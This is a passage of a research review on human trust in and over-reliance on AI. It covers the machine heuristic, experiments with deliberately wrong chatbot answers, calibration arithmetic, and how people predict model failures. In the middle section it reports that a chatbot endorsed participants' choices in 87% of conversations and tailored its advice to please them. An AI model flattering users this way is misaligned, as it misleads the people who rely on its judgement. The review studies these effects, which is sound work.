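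The belief was also much weaker in the game. On the index from −8 to 8, the AI proposer averaged −1.27, compared with −5.78 for the "typical AI" in the earlier study. The two studies used different questions and participants, so the comparison is rough. But people seem less sure that a particular AI is rational than that AI in general is, at least when that AI has just made them a ten-cent offer.

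### From rational to reliable

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, came closer to testing whether people rely more on a machine they think has no feelings. They asked 410 Americans to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and averaged 59. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness, and averaged 12. The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. When the answers differed, they switched 58% of the time.

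Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice considerably more often, while those who thought it had more feeling took its advice slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile, biased or unpredictable. The link with feeling fits step 2, but it is a correlation, and it was weaker than the link with intelligence. However, participants who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, though they did not take its advice more often.

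The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier. It was right 62.5% of the time, and the participants were right 62.7% of the time on their own. After the switching, their final accuracy was 63.1%.

The most direct support for step 2 comes from research on discrimination. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) found across seven studies that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, because they think of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People who expected to face discrimination were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. This could be a bad mistake, because a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions can learn to turn down women without feeling any hostility towards them, and will then apply what it has learned to every applicant.

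Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster on four studies with 1,252 participants, reported that people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Timing may explain why this conflicts with Jago and Laurin's finding. Jago and Laurin's participants were considering a future evaluation, whereas the poster's participants were judging an act of discrimination that had already happened.

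A machine without feelings can also seem harsh. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (2022), English, Denison and Friedman asked people to predict how human and computer judges would decide cases with limited evidence. In one case, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and the evidence against the bus company was either a witness who was right 85% of the time or the fact that the company owned 85% of the local buses. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the computer's likelihood of convicting at 5.30 and the human judge's at 4.61. In a later experiment, a taxi had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. Participants expected the computer to be more likely than the human to punish the taxi company and also more likely to reward it, but the difference was larger for punishment.

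Heyns had a similar worry about armed robots, which would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. A defendant who expects a computer to convict on thin evidence will not be reassured by its lack of emotion. The experiments on judges and on discrimination suggest that people draw both favourable and unfavourable conclusions from a machine's lack of emotion. But participants did not estimate how often a machine would go wrong, so the results don't show how much credit people give it for the human failures it removes.

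### The machine heuristic

People may also assume a system is reliable just because it is a machine, without thinking about feelings. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people use a *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are objective, precise and unbiased. Any sign that someone is dealing with a machine rather than a person can trigger it.

In a 2019 experiment by Sundar with 160 people making airline reservations, users were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who believed more strongly in the heuristic disclosed more than others to the machine, but not to the human. This is about as close as research on the heuristic comes to measuring a feeling of safety. The users' trust was partly justified, because a booking program has no use for a stolen card number, but hackers could break into the program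 and steal the number.

*Machine heuristic* (2024), from Pennsylvania State University, introduced a scale that measures how strongly someone holds the belief. The researchers gave 270 people an open-ended survey, tested possible questions on 448 more, and checked the result on another 411. The work produced seven items and six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Rigid" and "superfluous" are negative, and none of the six is about emotion. So someone can hold the belief strongly because machines seem expert or efficient, without considering whether machines get angry.

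Experiments with news show how much the heuristic matters when people have something specific to judge. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, recruited 477 people to read an article about gender-neutral language in Germany. The article was attributed to either a journalist or a news algorithm, though a person had written every version. The byline made no overall difference to how much readers trusted the article.

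Readers also rated their agreement with four statements, which described work done by a machine as objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate. The average was 3.79 out of 7, just below the midpoint, so the typical reader did not really hold this belief. Each extra point of belief was associated with about 0.32 points more trust in the article under the algorithm's byline, and about 0.10 points more under the journalist's. The same regression implies that only readers who scored above roughly 4.3 on this belief trusted the algorithm's article more than the journalist's.

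In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The tweet made either an accurate or an inaccurate claim. Participants who believed more strongly in the heuristic found the source more credible, more objective and less biased, but the human or AI label had no overall effect. Only strong believers rated the bot and the journalist differently, and this result came from an analysis that the researchers added after the planned ones.

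It is odd that people who believe in a rule of thumb about machines also find a human journalist more credible. The questionnaire may partly measure how much they trust any source. Jung and colleagues suggest instead that people still notice the label but no longer let it change their judgement. On either explanation, labelling something "AI" does little by itself to make the average person think it more reliable.

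### Distrust of people

People may trust machines partly because they have a low opinion of humans. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 scenarios, from finding out when someone invented the light bulb to wanting revenge. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. Adults received 35% of the choices, AI 28% and peers 25%. The students chose AI most often for factual questions.

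Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI, but the sample was small and the pattern was weak. The researchers built models to predict who would choose AI in three scenarios where it was the favourite. These models barely beat chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers emphasise a different measure, average precision, on which the models scored about 0.87, but even guessing scores high on that measure when most people make the same choice. The students also had to pick one of five guides, so those who ruled out the people had few options besides the machines.

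Even if deferred trust is real, it would not necessarily make a machine feel safer than it is. In the earlier illustration, a person made 100 errors, 60 of them from fatigue or anger. Suppose a cynical observer believes the person makes 150 errors and blames the extra 50 on anger. If this observer gives the machine full credit for the failures it removes and overlooks those it adds, they expect 150 − 110 = 40 errors from it, as before. With only half credit, they expect 95 instead of 70. Distrust of people makes the machine look better by comparison, which may well persuade someone to use it, but doesn't lower the number of errors they expect from it.

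### Tasks that seem to need feelings

For some tasks, people trust a machine less because it lacks feelings. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. As English and colleagues describe the results, people were about as willing to take financial advice from a computer as from a human, but greatly preferred a human's advice about dating. Castelo and colleagues also increased trust in an algorithm by making the task seem more objective. So a dating service might win customers by describing matchmaking as measuring compatibility, whether or not its matches were good.

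A larger and newer analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues supports a similar limit. They combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan (2025), and concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The second condition differs slightly from Castelo's, because even for an objective task like diagnosing a mole, a patient may want a doctor who treats her as an individual.

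On average across tasks, people seem slightly averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations, though it varied with the kind of task and how the AI was labelled. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for those written by humans. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to think that machines are better because they have no feelings.

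However, people increasingly take subjective questions to chatbots. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. Over time, participants asked the AI for a judgement or decision in a growing share of their subjective personal questions, and they underestimated how often they did this. This suggests that a lack of feelings no longer puts people off as much as the dating result would predict, although someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may not follow its answer.

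*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a moral choice with 572 people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told participants which kind of adviser they had, though only 64% of those advised by a person believed it. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly a full standard deviation on each measure, and the difference remained when the researchers excluded those who doubted that their adviser was human. The advisers' effort may explain part of this, since the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 65.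 Donations did not differ significantly between the groups.

The chatbot also endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts. In conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think the chatbot adjusted its advice to suit the participants, who then rated it as the more rational adviser.

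## Missing signs of doubt and the acceptance of wrong answers

A dermatologist who is unsure about a mole often shows it by looking at the photograph for longer than usual or asking a colleague to look. At the end of a long shift she may yawn or snap at a nurse, which gives anyone who notices a reason to check her next few readings. A mole classifier shows none of these signs, so its wrong readings look just like its right ones unless its designers add some measure of uncertainty.

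This suggests another way for a machine without human weaknesses to feel safer than it is. People who treat hesitation, irritation or tiredness as a warning may be reassured when they see none. They would then accept a machine's wrong answers when they would have checked the same answers from a person. This is only a hypothesis, but it doesn't depend on believing that machines are rational, so an even tone could also mislead someone who has no opinion about machines.

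A made-up example shows how useful such signs can be. Suppose the dermatologist misreads 50 of 1,000 moles. She hesitates over 30 of those 50, and over 95 of the 950 she reads correctly. A colleague who rechecks only these 125 readings will catch 30 of her 50 errors. Of the other 875 readings, 20 (2.3%) are wrong.

Now suppose the classifier also misreads 50 moles in 1,000, but shows no sign of doubt. The colleague has to pick 125 readings at random to check, and will catch about six errors. So the work is less safe without those signs, even if he knows exactly how often the classifier is wrong. If he also trusts its readings as much as the dermatologist's unhesitating ones, he will expect 2.3% of them to be wrong when the true figure is 5%, and the classifier will feel safer than it is.

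*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites research showing that people reveal their confidence through their words, response speed, movements and the sound of their voice. It also cites evidence that groups decide better than their individual members only when the members share how confident they are. This research doesn't cover irritation or yawning, so that part of the hypothesis rests on everyday experience. The signs can also mislead, because some people are confident but wrong.

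Chatbots can express doubt in words, but often don't. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that people take a chatbot's statement as confident if it contains no words such as "maybe". They add that the people who rate answers during a model's training often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct.

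### How sure a machine seems

Colombatto and Fleming ran seven preregistered experiments on how confident people think humans and machines are. In the first, 113 participants watched another agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained faint stripes. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed the agent was another participant in half of the trials and a robot in the other half. In fact, the researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from records of people who had done the task earlier.

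Participants gave the robot an average of 54.2 and the person 45.7. Most of the later experiments found a gap in the same direction.

| Experiment | Participants | What the agents did | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Found faint stripes, with human response times | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Found faint stripes, with fast and regular response times | 64.2 | 52.1 |
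| 3 | 56 | As in experiment 2, but with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Named the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

*Attributed confidence* is how sure an observer thinks an agent is, which differs from how likely the observer thinks the agent is to be right. A quiz player can be certain of an answer that the rest of the team knows is wrong. So these ratings don't measure perceived risk. Participants in the first experiment also rated the agents' competence afterwards, which is closer to a measure of perceived risk. They rated the robot 0.7 standard deviations higher than the person, although it had performed no better. But the ratings of confidence and competence were only weakly correlated (0.26).

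Beliefs about ability explain part of the gap. In the seventh experiment, 57 participants first watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both right about 65% of the time and stopped giving feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). A difference of 25 percentage points in past accuracy therefore moved the ratings by less than four points, while calling an agent a robot had moved them by more than eight in the first experiment. The comparison is rough, but it fits Colombatto and Fleming's suggestion that people also generally tend to see AI as confident.

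Overall, the gap vanished when the agents judged emotions. Colombatto and Fleming think that people may expect AI to be worse at this because it has no emotions itself, which would make it seem less confident. Participants also rated whichever agent they watched second as more confident. Some said afterwards that the human's choices had surprised them, so seeing people's mistakes may have made the AI look better by comparison.

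However, the human agents in these experiments gave no more signs of doubt than the machines did, and participants never saw a face or heard a voice. The experiments show that people think a machine is surer than a person even when both give the same signs, which differs from what the hypothesis predicts. *The Confidence Trap*, HotHardware's news report on the research, suggested AI's lack of emotion and visible cues as a possible explanation, but the experiments varied neither.

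Participants did use the one sign of hesitation they had, which was response time. They thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly, and this effect was stronger for the robot than for the person. This could easily mislead someone using a chatbot, because a slow reply may only mean that the servers are busy.

### Measuring over-reliance

A machine's apparent confidence affects safety only if it changes what people do. In Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment, 52 participants looked for the stripes themselves, then saw another participant's or an algorithm's choice and could change their own. When the two choices differed, participants switched about 30% of the time. The odds of switching were roughly four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from a person, though the algorithm was no more accurate.

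Participants in that experiment didn't rate the advisers' confidence, so it can't show that they switched because the algorithm seemed sure. They may have doubted themselves instead. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes a study in which people felt less sure of their own answers, and changed them more often, when they believed their partner was a machine, even though they performed no worse.

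Switching is one of several measures of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. The simplest measure is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the system's. It also counts people who would have given that answer anyway, so many researchers record an answer before the advice and count only the changes. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

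Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. To measure over-reliance, researchers must also know whether the advice was wrong, which is easiest if they plant errors in it.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these measures suit chatbots poorly. A user may accept one paragraph of a reply and reject the next, or adopt the way a chatbot frames a problem without adopting its answer. They also concede that evidence from everyday use is limited, and that the known harms there are often isolated cases. Among reported AI incidents, they counted more cases of over-reliance as AI use grew, but that doesn't show that the average user checks less.

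### Deliberately wrong answers

The best-known experiments with planted errors come from Shaw and Nave (2026) at the Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

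In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. When participants consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced would also count as having surrendered.

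The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot, which was about half of them. They therefore both asked for and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot would give one (0.528 × 0.798). The 80% also measures agreement, so it has the weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Some participants would probably have made the same mistake alone, because people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

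Accuracy is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. Participants who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Because access was assigned at random, the wrong answers caused the 14-percentage-point drop from the accuracy of those who worked alone.

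Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. If the chatbot's answers were right and wrong equally often, participants' overall accuracy was about 51%, slightly better than that of people working alone, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, and nobody in this experiment told them which answers were wrong.

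In a later experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how well participants told right advice from wrong. In another, participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, entry in a lottery, and immediate feedback after each puzzle. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without the payment and feedback. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. Across all the experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time.

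People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Studies often fail to find such a link between trust and reliance.

### "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" is the plainest sign of doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say it when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

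The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about, so that a language model was likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three wrong answers they had saved in advance for each question. This time, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it.

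Across the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

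The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported these results alongside a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. That rise comes from a different experiment, in which people declined to answer only 17% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. The rate without AI may have been lower in this experiment because the confidence question encouraged people to guess.

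Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Every question included a reminder of these terms. People with AI now declined 8% of the time, still far below the 41% for people without it. They answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, so they lost around six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

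The researchers argue that deferring to the AI can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who would get 27.5% of such questions right alone would do better to copy any source that is right more often, and most people have probably found chatbots more reliable than that on ordinary factual questions. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest questions but often got the others right, so participants with one of those models might have gained by copying it. The experiments show that people fail to pick out an AI's wrong answers, but not that they trust AI too much on average.

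### What could explain the acceptance

Neither set of experiments compared the AI with a human adviser. People might have copied a wrong answer just as readily from a stranger or a printed card. The researchers also didn't vary how emotional or hesitant the AI seemed. Shaw and Nave describe AI as "emotion-neutral" in their theory, but none of their experiments tests whether that matters.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, offer a simpler explanation: fluency, speed and convenience take the place of checking. A chatbot writes a clear answer within seconds, while looking up the uniform in a film takes longer. But convenience can't just mean that asking is easy. In the last film experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and even when participants weren't paid for accuracy, the share of the time they declined to answer fell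 from 35% to 1%. Seeing an answer on the screen seems to be enough to make people stop declining. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, find it easier to commit themselves when an answer is available, or miss their own doubts because the answer reads so smoothly.

Researchers could test whether missing signs of doubt lead people to accept wrong answers by having a person and a machine give the same wrong answers, sometimes calmly and sometimes hesitantly. If the calm person misled people as often as the calm machine did, tone would matter more than the kind of adviser. If hesitation made people check the person's answers but not the machine's, having the machine express uncertainty would do little good.

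### A hundred uses without a failure

Some people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. But when failures are rare, most users see no errors that could teach them to rely on it less. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. They suggest that reliance grows with each satisfactory use, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it. They present this as a concept, not a measured trend, but simple arithmetic shows why it could happen.

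Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of uses, independently each time. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

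| Uses without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | The shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A record of 100 uses without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. The true rate may be lower, but 100 uses are too few to show that. A 3% failure rate may not matter for questions about films, but it may matter a great deal for readings that could miss a melanoma. A clinic that wanted to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 readings without a failure.

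The calculation also assumes that the user notices every failure. Someone who notices only a quarter of them could see none in 100 uses even if the system fails in nearly 12% of uses. Participants in the film experiments could not tell which answers were wrong unless they already knew the film. Past uses must also resemble future ones, because 10,000 correct readings of straight photographs are weak evidence that a system will read tilted ones correctly.

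The same arithmetic applies to a person's record, but observers can usually learn from more than the number of times the person fails. With the earlier numbers, a colleague who watches the dermatologist read 100 moles correctly will see her hesitate about ten times, and can learn which kinds of mole she finds difficult. The colleague would get no such hints from watching the classifier read 100 moles correctly.

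## Predicting failures one has not yet seen

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question before relying on it, so users ask it a few things and guess from the answers how it will do on the rest. People judge each other the same way. They expect someone who can do calculus to be able to add, and a dermatologist who recognises a rare skin cancer to recognise a wart. Step 3 of the argument, that people undercount the failures a machine adds, depends largely on how well such guesses work for machines.

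Intuitions about how behaviour carries over from task to task work for people because people learn most things in roughly the same order and find roughly the same things hard. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that these intuitions are "dramatically off the mark" for AI models because the models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as common sense.

Two sets of tests from mid-2026 give some idea of how far off they might be. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports how six leading models did on 85 visual problems, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people who took the exam averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The models also tended to solve different problems from one another, so knowing one model's gaps is little help in predicting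 another's.

An exam in one kind of skill can't show how common such gaps are in ordinary work. The results in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested AI agents on long computer tasks, are less extreme. The agents found 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours hard, compared with 57% of those that would take 30 minutes to two hours and 44% of shorter ones. Human difficulty is therefore a fair guide to what these agents will find hard, but many tasks that are quick for people are hard for them too. For example, an agent that works from occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up window, which a person does without thinking.

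### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) express this guessing in symbols. A user starts with a belief b(x|f), between 0 and 1, that a system *f* will correctly answer a question *x* that the user hasn't asked yet. After seeing how *f* answers a different question, x′, the user holds a new belief, b(x|x′,f). They call this the *human generalisation function*. It describes people rather than machines, and two equally accurate systems can differ greatly in how well people's guesses match what the systems can do.

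Their example compares two systems. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second is at least as good as the first on every question. But someone who tries the first may soon find that it can only do arithmetic and use it only for that, while someone who sees the second do multivariable calculus may well trust it with all three subjects.

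With 100 questions in each subject, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If wrong answers do no harm, the second user is better off. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the second user would have been better off with the weaker system.

More generally, if a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does α units of harm, using the system for a question does more good than harm on average when *b* − α(1 − *b*) is above zero, or equivalently when *b* is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if the harm equals the good, and 99% if the harm is 99 times the good.

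To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, since a model's answer about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't show whether it can add. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those.

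BERT predicted these changes of mind fairly well, scoring 0.81 where chance would score 0.5, so people's guesses follow a pattern. One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know". BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

Some of the guesses were badly wrong. Participants saw Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality, and became more confident that it could identify which of two acts was clearly wrong. The acts were stabbing a man in the heart and taking away a son's games because he had skipped school, and Llama-2 answered incorrectly. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on a nearly identical problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar pattern that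 Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but does poorly at recognising examples of it.

### Are better models harder to predict?

The best-known result from this research is that larger models did worse where mistakes had serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues tested eight models, all long since outperformed by newer ones, and scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

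| Model | Right and wrong answers matter equally | Wrong answers matter 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

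The second column, though, weights wrong answers so heavily that the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model went on to get wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it, on average, about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. For Alpaca, the weakest model, it is about 61%. The difference between the models is tiny. More importantly, people would have expected any of them to get most of these questions right.

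The researchers also adjusted the scores for how many questions each model got wrong, so making fewer errors barely improves GPT-4's score in the second column. The result therefore shows that the better model's failures were no easier to foresee, not that a cautious user would have been safer with Alpaca. Even this finding depends on BERT, which the researchers used in place of the participants to calculate the scores. The participants had judged an unnamed model, so their answers can't show how much more they would have expected from a model they knew was GPT-4.

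A smaller test compared guesses about machines with guesses about people. Participants knew that the chemistry and logic answers they saw came from both, but not which were which. When they were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. Since participants couldn't tell the two apart, the difference can't have come from a belief about machines. They were using the same rules to judge both, and those rules worked better for people's answers.

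### Projection of human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose what one of those rules might be. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI system, and that whatever is easy for a person is easy for the system. This is *projection of human difficulty*. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects an AI to have with a task is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

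where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who goes entirely by human difficulty.

Projection affects what people learn from each success or failure. Imagine a teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be able or weak, and who sees the student attempt one problem. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the teacher sees | How often an able student does this | How often a weak student does this | Chance that this student is able |
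|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |

A teacher is right to react strongly when a student solves a hard problem or fails an easy one, because those results are the most informative. A user who reasons this way about an AI will be overconfident after it succeeds at something hard and too distrustful after it fails at something easy.

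To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gathered 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people, and its success was almost unrelated to how difficult people found them. It failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems.

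The researchers then had 911 people try some of these problems and estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle where people do. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, their estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, and those for a person fell by about twice as much. They also seemed to think machines are better at mathematics, since 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person.

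In the next part, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. A success raised the estimate by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points harder the first problem was, and a failure lowered it by about 0.8 points more for every 10 points easier. Both results fit projection. However, participants always made predictions about a hard problem, so some may simply have reasoned from one hard problem to another.

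### Giving the machine everything

To test whether more experience helps, Dreyfuss and Raux had another 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person and see whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give it only the high-school problems.

Half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The rest met it as a "black box", which the instructions described in impersonal language. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black box group, and 55% of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73%. In an earlier, larger sample, people were also less likely to give the black box both kinds of problem, but they weren't more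 likely to choose the best policy. The researchers think those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard.

Projection predicts the over-reliance on Morgan. Someone who sees the AI beat people at high-school mathematics concludes that it is more able and so must beat them at grade-school mathematics too. In the researchers' model, a user who projects completely never settles on using the AI for only one of the two. But this over-reliance came from making the machine seem more human. Step 2 of the argument is that people trust machines because they lack human weaknesses, but in this experiment a machine with fewer human features led to better decisions.

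Projection also makes people too distrustful. Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents, responds to each question by choosing from a set of answers that people have checked in advance, and it sometimes chooses the wrong one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from real conversations, followed by two useless ones. For some participants, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on brands of baby food.

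Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but the stranger ones lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the others did. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the rest. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the stranger mistakes and 3.3% of the rest used it, which is only about six people against fifteen. These parents easily noticed an unfamiliar failure but gave it too much weight, since Dewey's answers are mostly useful and confusing car seats with baby food doesn't make its advice on either any worse.

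### Strange but easy to learn

Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) but didn't find it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, it is best to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

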